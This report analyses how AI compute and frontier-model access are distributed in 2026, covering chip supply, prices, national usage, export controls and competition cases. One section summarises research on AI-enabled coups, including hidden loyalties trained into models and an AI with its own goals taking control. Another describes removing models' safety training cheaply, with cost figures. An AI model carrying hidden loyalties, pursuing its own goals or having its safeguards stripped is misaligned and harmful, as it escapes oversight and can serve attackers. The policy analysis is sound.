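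Suppliers have good reasons not to use this power. SpaceX would give up more than $37 billion a year, while Amazon and Google would reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic. Competition authorities might also object if a cloud company withheld chips from a rival.

Anthropic has tried to make itself harder for suppliers to pressure by writing software that can move work between chips from four makers. It is also starting Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide buildings and power for data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. This makes it less dependent on the cloud companies but more dependent on Broadcom and the lenders, and TSMC still makes nearly all of the chips. Suppliers have the most power over a developer when it needs capacity it has not yet contracted, as a company growing as fast as Anthropic always does.

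### Training, serving customers and research

Developers use compute to train the models they release, answer customers' requests, and do internal research, which includes experiments, failed training runs and employees' own use of the models. The same chips can often do all three, so these uses compete for them.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how Anthropic divided its $8.95 billion spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026:

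| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic does not publish how it splits its compute between training and research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and all research and training. Anthropic found that safety work received 6% of its compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), though that week may not be typical.

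Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. If it had moved a tenth of its training and research spending to serving paying customers, it could have increased their capacity by about a quarter, assuming the chips were interchangeable. The shortage is therefore partly a result of its decision to invest in the next model. A company that stopped investing in new models would have plenty of capacity for a while, but would probably lose customers later.

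A very large training run leaves a company with fewer chips for other work. In late 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described an Epoch AI analyst's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to answer users and run experiments.

When chips run short, a developer can cap usage, raise prices, turn customers away or delay a model. A shortage was at least part of the reason that Anthropic capped usage of Fable and cut off Windsurf, and that Moonshot halted new subscriptions.

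A developer can also get chips at short notice by paying more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its customers got more capacity, but smaller developers had to compete for the same chips. Chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

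### Whether compute is the main barrier to entry

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

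An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ suitable operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip, or about 70 million chip-hours

At an illustrative $3 an hour, this final training run for a frontier model costs about $210 million. Anthropic's whole computing fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed it in two and a half days. Hundreds of companies and most rich countries could afford such a run, so its cost is not what prevents them from building a frontier model.

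A newcomer would first have to know what to train. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have paid for nearly 30 runs of that size, and much of it presumably went on finding out which methods work. Without those results, a newcomer would have to repeat many of the experiments, hire people who remember the results, or distil someone else's model. It would then need more chips to serve customers.

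Kaplan's other evidence also suggests that method matters. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its later model o3, and predicting text is what the first and usually largest stage of training teaches. But on an index of abilities that Anthropic uses internally, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. OpenAI had improved o3 through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but good tasks and scoring can produce much more improvement with the same chips.

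Kaplan had a reason to stress other sources of progress, because he was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit AI development according to how well models predict text. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI attributes its rapid gains in that first stage in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. These accounts are compatible if discovering better methods takes large amounts of compute and applying them once takes much less.

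Chinese developers own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but one of their models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the frontier by only about three months on general tests. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead (cited in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If so, a shortage of compute delays a capable competitor by months, though it may still keep that competitor from serving many customers.

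### Chip export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, most recently the H20. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for those chips too, which halted sales, but it allowed sales again that summer.

President Trump went further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It also capped total shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's even stronger Blackwell chips remained off limits. In April, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export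 the H200. The US government has reversed its chip export policy several times, so these terms may not last.

How much the permitted chips help depends on what they are used for. According to Epoch AI's model, a top-end Blackwell system has eight times the H200's capacity for running AI agents, but its advantage in raw calculation is much smaller. Chinese developers with H200s would therefore be less disadvantaged in training models than in running them for users.

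Export controls can also be evaded. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. That is enough to train a frontier model, but little compared with the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the five American companies owned a year later. Renting chips abroad may matter more, and the United States has been closing the loopholes that allow it. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

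The gap comes from lower Chinese spending as well as the controls. Heffernan also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, but they would have to spend over seven times as much to match the American companies' spending. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. Opponents of the controls see this as proof that the controls create a competitor, while supporters point out that China's share of the world's compute has fallen.

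### Public computing power

Several governments offer researchers and small companies computing time they could not afford at commercial prices. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It pools time on government computers with donations from companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, an amount Anthropic spent on compute in less than two months of 2026. Congress had not provided the money by the end of 2025.

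The European Union's "AI factories" give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, along with technical help. The EU had chosen 19 sites by late 2025. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The table compares it with other public programmes, as of 2025, and with private compute.

| Compute | Approximate size |
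|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 H100-class chips |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 H100-class chips |
| IndiaAI Mission, subsidised use of private companies' chips | 38,000 chips of various kinds |
| Colossus 1, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic | 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| All the compute Anthropic used in December 2025 | 1.19 million H100-equivalents |

Larger public projects are planned. The EU wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and in October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. A single gigafactory or the Argonne machine would come close to Colossus 1 in size, but private clusters will have grown by the time these projects open.

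JUPITER could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months, under the same assumptions as before, if every other user gave up their time. A public laboratory with the right methods could therefore train a model as large as most of the Claude models of 2026. The laboratory would have no computing time left for the experiments that produce those methods, and it could not serve the finished model to the public while scientists were using the machine for climate or medical research. If it published the weights, people with their own servers could run the model themselves, but everyone else would still need a private cloud company to run it.

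## Who uses frontier models, and at what price

A developer has enough chips to serve only a limited number of requests, and its users don't all have access to the same model. The table ranks users of Anthropic's models by the strongest one they could use in December 2026.

| User | Strongest model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Unreleased research versions of Claude | Whatever the company decides |
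| Vetted organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved work only |
| Paying customers | Claude Fable 5.2 | Safeguards, usage caps and price |
| Free users | A weaker Claude model | Tighter usage caps |

Anyone who can pay for a large enough server can also run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails Fable by about three months on general tests.

Vetted users gain little outside the restricted fields, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. The developer's own staff can have a much larger advantage. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Just before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its staff presumably had a model that could complete about twice as many of these projects as any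 model the company sold.

### How long the public waits

Developers rarely announce when their employees start using a model, so outsiders can usually measure only part of the wait between internal use and public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The visible gaps in 2026 were shorter. About two months passed between Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, and roughly two weeks between the limited and general releases of GPT-5.6.

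Mathematical results give another way to date a model. According to a summary that accompanies Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), an unreleased research version of Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a then unsolved problem about where a particular function equals zero, by raising the share of relevant zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis predicts from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

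The summary was online by mid-August. Customers waited at least two weeks for that model if Anthropic released it as Fable 5.1, or about three months if it became Fable 5.2. Anthropic may never have released it in that form. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced further mathematical results in November and December, and it is too early to know how long the public will wait for those models.

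These cases suggest a wait of two weeks to three months in 2026, counting from the first outside evidence that a model existed. Employees had each model before then, so the full wait is longer, possibly by months.

### Use by country

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had only 33%.

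The table combines those figures with earlier ones from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2026). The "Global North" here includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
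| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio of use in the North to use in the South stayed close to 1.8. Between the first and last rows, use grew by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South. For poorer countries to catch up, their use would have to grow by a larger percentage than the North's.

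Anthropic publishes a different measure, which covers only its own chatbot, Claude.ai:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

A country that uses Claude exactly as much as its population would predict scores 1. Australia accounted for 1.6% of use in February 2026 and scored 4.1, which implies that it has about 0.39% of the working-age population:

1.6 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 4.1

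India accounted for 5.8% of use in November 2025, more than any country except the United States. Per person, however, Anthropic ranked it 101st of 116 countries. Anthropic had published an index of 0.27 for India that September. Together, these figures imply that India has about 21.5% of the working-age population in the comparison:

5.8 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 0.27

The average working-age Australian used Claude roughly 15 times as much as the average Indian, though the figures are some months apart. Nigeria scored 0.2 and Singapore 4.6.

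Income accounts for much of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher output per person tends to have an index about 0.7% higher. If that held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

Claude use also depends on the kind of work people do. Western Australia, which relies on mining, has the highest output per person of any Australian state but uses Claude less than expected for its population. New South Wales is slightly poorer than average but uses it more, probably because it has more workers in finance and technology. In India, 45.2% of the tasks people brought to Claude were related to software, the highest share of any country, and four states accounted for over half of the country's use.

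The gap in use between countries has not been closing. Anthropic (2026) calculates that, after adjusting for population, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of Claude use in February, up from 45% in its previous report. Within the United States, use is becoming more even across states and could be roughly equal in five to nine years.

ChatGPT seems to be spreading faster in poor countries. In a study OpenAI published in September 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that by May ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. OpenAI has also cut prices in some of them. In August 2025 it launched a plan in India for ₹399 a month, less than $5, and in November it began offering new subscribers a free year. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings, because fast growth from a small base can still leave a large gap.

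### What the counts leave out

One provider's users can differ greatly from another's. Women made up only 12% of the respondents whose survey answers Anthropic (2026) linked to their use of Claude. Chatterji and colleagues found that slightly more than half of ChatGPT users whose names suggested a gender had typically feminine names. Anthropic's survey doesn't represent all its users, but the difference is too large to treat Claude's users as typical of people who use AI.

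Anthropic's country figures cover only its Free, Pro and Max plans, so they exclude companies that use Claude through an API or a cloud provider. Anthropic also locates users by IP address, so someone in Shanghai using a virtual private network may be counted as a user in Singapore.

Anthropic's data leave out a student in Lagos who uses DeepSeek's app and a bank in Jakarta that runs Qwen on its own server. These gaps probably make poorer countries look further behind than they are, because Chinese models are often free or cheap. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

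Microsoft's figures cover more tools, but they count a single visit to any of 19 products the same as daily use. They put China at 16.4%, though Forsal.pl notes that official Chinese statistics are much higher. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft has too little data for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, so it gives them their region's average, and its coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The figures are therefore least reliable for some of the places where access is most in doubt. They also probably miss open-weight models running on private servers.

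Price is only one barrier to use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and a lack of skills. The World Bank expects developing countries to gain most from cheap models adapted to particular tasks and local languages.

### The price of one job

Developers charge API customers by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, which the model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, which it writes. Suppose a company asks it to repair a large program, and the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 500,000:

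(2 × $8) + (0.5 × $40) = $36

The company may pay less if the model repeatedly processes the same files, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it has already processed and stored. If that rate applied to 1.5 million of the input tokens, the job would cost about $24. Anthropic's faster service would double the original price to $72.

At the $2 and $10 that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same number of tokens would cost $9.

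Whether $36 is expensive depends on a worker's hourly pay. Anthropic estimates that an American worker would earn an average of $47.90 an hour for the tasks people bring to Claude.ai. In India's official labour survey, regular salaried workers earned an average of about ₹21,000 a month in 2024, or roughly $1.25 an hour for a 200-hour month. Software engineers there earn more, so the table also includes one at an illustrative $5 an hour.

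| Worker | Hourly pay | Time to earn $36 (Fable 5.2) | Time to earn $9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doing typical Claude tasks | $47.90 | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Indian software engineer | $5 | 7 hours | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Average Indian salaried worker | $1.25 | 29 hours | 7 hours |

An American company comes out ahead if Fable saves its employee more than 45 minutes. For an Indian company, Fable has to save most of an engineer's working day, so Kimi can be the better choice even if its work is somewhat worse. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. A weaker model may need several attempts, which would reduce its price advantage.

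Customers already seem to spend more on valuable work. Anthropic found that conversations about a marketing manager's tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about an editor's, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors. Anthropic's Opus models, which cost more than its smaller ones, handled 54% of sessions in its coding tool but 10% of conversations in its chat and office products.

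### How fast prices fall

The price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of the best model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those rates the example job would have cost $90, although GPT-4 could not have done it. More than three and a half years later, a leading model's tokens are therefore only about 60% cheaper.

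Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions was falling by a factor of about 40 a year.

The pattern continued in 2026. The example job would have cost $112.50 with Mythos Preview in April and $45 with Fable 5 when it came out in June. It now costs $36 with a more capable model.

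Competition can lower prices even faster. Axios reported that Fable 5.1 kept the $10 and $50 rates when Anthropic released it on 1 September. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October at a fifth of those rates, and by Raschka's measure it matched Fable 5.1. The price of that level of ability on general tests therefore fell by 80% in under two months. The fall would look smaller on harder tasks, where Kimi is further behind.

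Customers' bills have not fallen as much as the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens while they reason and companies give them longer jobs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that businesses might rebel against the cost.

### Which customers bring in the money

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). That is about $8.3 billion of $33.2 billion, or an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. No customer accounted for more than 10%. In 2025 the two largest accounted for 12% each, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), so Anthropic has become less dependent on any single customer.

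Below the top five, about 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over the year to September, and more than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and that subscriptions brought in only $789 million of almost $4.6 billion. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to serve large American businesses before individual subscribers or free users when computing power runs short. Revenue is a poor guide to how many people use Claude, however. Anthropic did not name its largest customers, and if some of them make coding tools, each could be giving a very large number of programmers access to Claude.

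Many of those businesses buy Claude through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). Reuters calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected on these sales in 2025.

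Customers also depend heavily on their suppliers. In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, which ITPro cites, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day.

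## Arguments for concentrated and for widespread access

A company that depends on one AI supplier must accept that supplier's prices and rules, as well as the effects of orders from the supplier's government. Concerns about market power, political power and national dependence are reasons to widen access, while the main reason to restrict it is to prevent misuse.

### Market power

Competition officials and economists usually argue along these lines:

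1. Building a frontier model takes so much money, computing power and know-how that only a few companies can do it.
2. Some of those companies, or their investors, also own things that rivals need, such as clouds, chips and popular apps.
3. A company in that position gains by charging more, favouring its own products, and buying or shutting out its rivals.

Therefore, unless someone intervenes, customers will pay more and have less choice.

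Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could give its own AI products better prices or priority access to computing power. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey think workers could face both lower wages when AI displaces them and higher prices for AI.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to demand internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the cloud companies received shares and some rights to revenue in return for their investments, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The cloud companies could also see confidential information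 about the developers' methods, finances and customers, although all three build competing models. FTC staff warned that these companies might withhold chips from other developers, make it harder for their partners to leave, or use what they learned to build rival products.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the companies' documents extend only to September 2024. Since then, OpenAI has gained the right to sell through any cloud, and Anthropic can now run its models on chips from four makers. These changes weaken the concern about lock-in but not the concern about confidential information.

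Prices are the weakest part of the case. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 on general tests at a fifth of the price within two months, which could not happen in a market closed to newcomers. However, Anthropic's margins are high. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.2 billion, and the computing power that served paying customers cost at most $2.38 billion:

2.38 ÷ 16.2 ≈ 15%

A company that keeps 85 cents of each dollar after paying for the chips may have market power, but it also has to fund research on its next model from that money, much as a drug company uses its profits to fund its next drug. Market power is more plausible over customers who need the best model, because they have two or three suppliers to choose from. Customers who can use a model as good as the best one three months ago have several cheap suppliers.

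Most of the recent competition cases concern the routes to customers and the supply of chips, not the price of a model.

| Authority | Company | What it is examining | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meta | Whether it shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp | Temporary order in force, investigation continuing |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Microsoft | Its hold on business software, including whether rivals can compete with its Copilot assistant | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
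| US Justice Department | Nvidia | Its general conduct and its purchase of Hugging Face | Asking questions; no lawsuit |
| US FTC | Arm | Whether it uses its control of processor designs against rivals in data-centre chips | Reported investigation |

Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face could affect open-weight models most, because most people get them there. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says the site will keep working with other companies' chips. The EU may not be able to review the deal. Its rules normally require at least two of the companies to each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Bologa puts Hugging Face's entire revenue at $150 million.

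The CMA's case matters because many office workers will use whichever assistant comes with their software. About 20 million people in Britain use Microsoft's business products each month, and the CMA wants to know whether other AI suppliers have "a level playing field". Microsoft says all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

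### Political power

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the organisation Forethought, argued that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. In outline:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do most of this work.
3. A few people could control such systems while nobody else has anything comparable.

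Therefore those few could take power, or make their hold on it permanent, without the consent of many others.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. The head of a government or company could order AI systems to be loyal to them personally. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Wider access directly addresses only the last of these. Giving every citizen a good chatbot would not stop military systems from obeying a president who ignored the courts, so they also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties.

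As of December 2026, no model can replace an army or a civil service, and developers' staff seem to be only weeks or months ahead of the public. That lead could grow if AI takes over more of the research, because a company slightly ahead could use its model to extend its lead. Someone plotting a coup would also have to trust the AI. If the system had goals of its own, putting it in charge of weapons might leave the plotter with nothing, a risk that might deter a careful person but not a reckless one.

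An existing government using AI to entrench itself seems a nearer danger than a company using AI to seize power. Governments already have police, records and legal authority. They mainly lack the staff to watch everyone, and AI could do that work well before it could win a war.

This argument requires that no group have sole access to the strongest models, so that courts, legislators, auditors and rival companies have comparable ones. It is not an argument for publishing every model's weights. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, takes a similar view of economic power. According to Infobae's *Ribera defiende una regulación europea de la IA* (2026), she accepts that the technology giants owe their position partly to success, but wants mechanisms to keep so much capacity from staying in a few hands.

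### Misuse

Toh and Jain hold that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. The case for this is:

1. A capable model can do work for which attackers would otherwise need skilled people.
2. An attacker needs one weakness, while defenders have to find and repair all of them.
3. A developer can cut off an attacker who uses a hosted model, but not one who has the weights.

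Therefore wide access to the strongest models would help attackers sooner than it helped defenders.

Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing time. Another team undid safety training with only about 100 training examples.

Those models date from 2023, and today's are much larger. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about three servers with eight B300 chips each just to hold it, so suppose someone rents four to leave room for training. At $40 to $64 an hour each, a full day would cost:

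4 × 24 × $40 to $64 ≈ $3,800 to $6,100

Many criminal groups could pay that, although training a model spread over several servers takes skills that fewer of them have.

Hosting reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a hosted model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, but in such a case the developer can notice and close the account.

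People who favour open weights reply that defenders can use the models too. This argument is fairly good for software, where a patch can reach millions of computers in a day if their owners install it, but much weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

A US government agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew. Two years later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. The evidence for restriction is now stronger, at least in cybersecurity, though a release should still be judged by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

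### Dependence

Ten civil society organisations that wrote to European competition authorities about Hugging Face were worried about Europe's "strategic autonomy" as well as competition. The general argument is:

1. Companies, hospitals and ministries are building frontier models into work they would struggle to do without them.
2. Nearly all of these models come from American and Chinese companies, whose governments can order them to stop serving foreigners.
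3. A country without a model of its own cannot quickly replace one that it loses.

Therefore such a country should build its own models or hold copies that nobody can switch off.

The American export order of June 2026 showed that close allies can be cut off. A supplier can also delay foreigners' access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency began using Mythos only in September, although an earlier press report had listed the agency among those granted access in June.

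For ordinary work, keeping a copy of another model limits the danger. A country with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough servers to run it would fall back about three months in general ability if it lost Claude, GPT and Gemini together. In cybersecurity it would fall back six months or more. It would also rely on Chinese developers to keep publishing new models, and on American chips to run them. The letter to the European authorities similarly warns that Europe could swap dependence on foreign models for dependence on Nvidia's chips.

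Dependence can be mutual. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the American companies' chip supplier needs, so Europe could retaliate against a long cutoff. Kenya or Bangladesh could not do the same, so the argument is strongest for poorer countries.

### Where the arguments conflict

Restricting a model to vetted users makes it harder for criminals to get, but it also gives the developer and its government more power over everyone else. A foreign hospital has to ask them for access, and a journalist or opposition party may have no way to apply. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can cut off access for either the hospital or the criminals.

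Safety can also conflict with competition law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "coordinated pacing" of AI development, and executives of competing companies publicly supported him. On 18 September AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the subscribers acknowledge the safety risks but say the companies are not allowed to respond by restricting competition. Perlman (2026) reports in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that a senior American official said on 17 September that enforcers needed to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

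The arguments for concentrated and widespread access conflict only in part. Market power and political power are both less worrying if five companies have equally strong hosted models, and that can happen without giving criminals the weights. But if all five companies are American, this does little for a country worried about an American export order.

### One model under three regimes

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use. The software's maker needs 60 days to repair the flaw after learning of it. One hospital installs repairs after 7 days and another after 90. If criminals do not have the model from the start, they get an equally strong one after 180 days. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to count how long criminals can attack each hospital:

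days exposed = day the hospital installs the repair − day criminals can first attack

With open weights, the maker and the criminals both find the flaw on the first day, so the fast hospital is exposed for 67 days and the slow one for 150. With vetted access, a maker that belongs to the programme finds the flaw alone. Criminals can attack only from day 60, when the maker publishes its repair and they can use weaker models to work out the flaw from it.

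| Who has the model | Fast hospital | Slow hospital |
|---|---|---|
| One state, which reports the flaw at once | 7 days | 90 days |
| One state, which keeps the flaw secret | 67 days, from day 180 | 150 days, from day 180 |
| Vetted users, including the maker | 7 days | 90 days |
| Vetted users, none of whom checks this software | 67 days, from day 180 | 150 days, from day 180 |
| Everyone | 67 days | 150 days |

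Restricting the model spares each hospital 60 days of danger, but only if someone with access finds the flaw and reports it. Otherwise the danger starts later and lasts just as long. The slow hospital would gain more by installing repairs within a week, which would spare it 83 days under any of the regimes.

With open weights, more people would look for flaws and might help repair them, a benefit the calculation leaves out. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software already get more reports than they can handle, so extra searching may not lead to faster repairs.

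A state with sole use of the model would be tempted to keep some software flaws secret to use for spying. The US National Security Agency reportedly did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, criminals or spies used the tool in an attack called WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The agency had therefore failed to keep the tool to itself, and the attack harmed hospitals in an allied country.

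When a single state holds a model, every other country is vulnerable to that state, and its own citizens cannot check how it uses the model. Vetted access reduces both problems if the programme includes foreigners and independent researchers. Open weights do the most to limit concentrated political power and dependence on whoever holds the model, but they are the worst option for a hospital with nobody to install software fixes.

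### Remedies

Each of the main proposals would help with some of these problems, and most would make another one worse.

| Remedy | What it would reduce | What it could worsen | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers on equal terms | Market power | Misuse, if developers cannot refuse risky customers | Competition authorities |
| Shared control of the strongest models | Political power | Market power, if rivals start to coordinate | Company boards; governments, if a law requires it |
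| Disclosure of internal use | Political power | Little, if regulators keep secrets | The EU and California, in part |
| Publicly owned models | Dependence and market power | Political power, if ministers control the model | The government that pays |
| Delayed release of weights | Misuse | Dependence | The developer's own government |
| Sharing access with poorer countries | Dependence | Misuse, if nobody monitors use | Donors, through contracts; governments, through treaties |

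Equal access has the strongest enforcement behind it. In October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving only its own. It let them back in March 2026 for a fee that European officials considered as bad as the ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gave Meta five working days to restore free access while the investigation continues. If Meta disobeys, it could face fines of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties.

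That order opens an app to competing models. A similar duty on model developers would protect customers like Windsurf, which lost most of its access to Claude when a rival of Anthropic seemed about to buy it. The duty would need an exception for safety, and a regulator able to tell a real safety reason from an excuse.

Regulators sometimes settle for voluntary commitments instead of opening a formal investigation. A British inquiry recommended investigating Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses under the country's new digital market powers, but Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the Competition and Markets Authority chose to negotiate voluntary steps. The companies have since dropped data transfer fees for customers who switch providers, according to The Indian Express.

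Under shared control, no single person could direct a developer's strongest model at a sensitive task. A company could require approval from two separate groups, keep records that neither can alter, and give an outside body access to the same model. Its board could adopt these rules immediately, but it could also drop them. A law would be more durable, but it would also have to apply to the government's own models, and a government is unlikely to enforce it strictly against itself.

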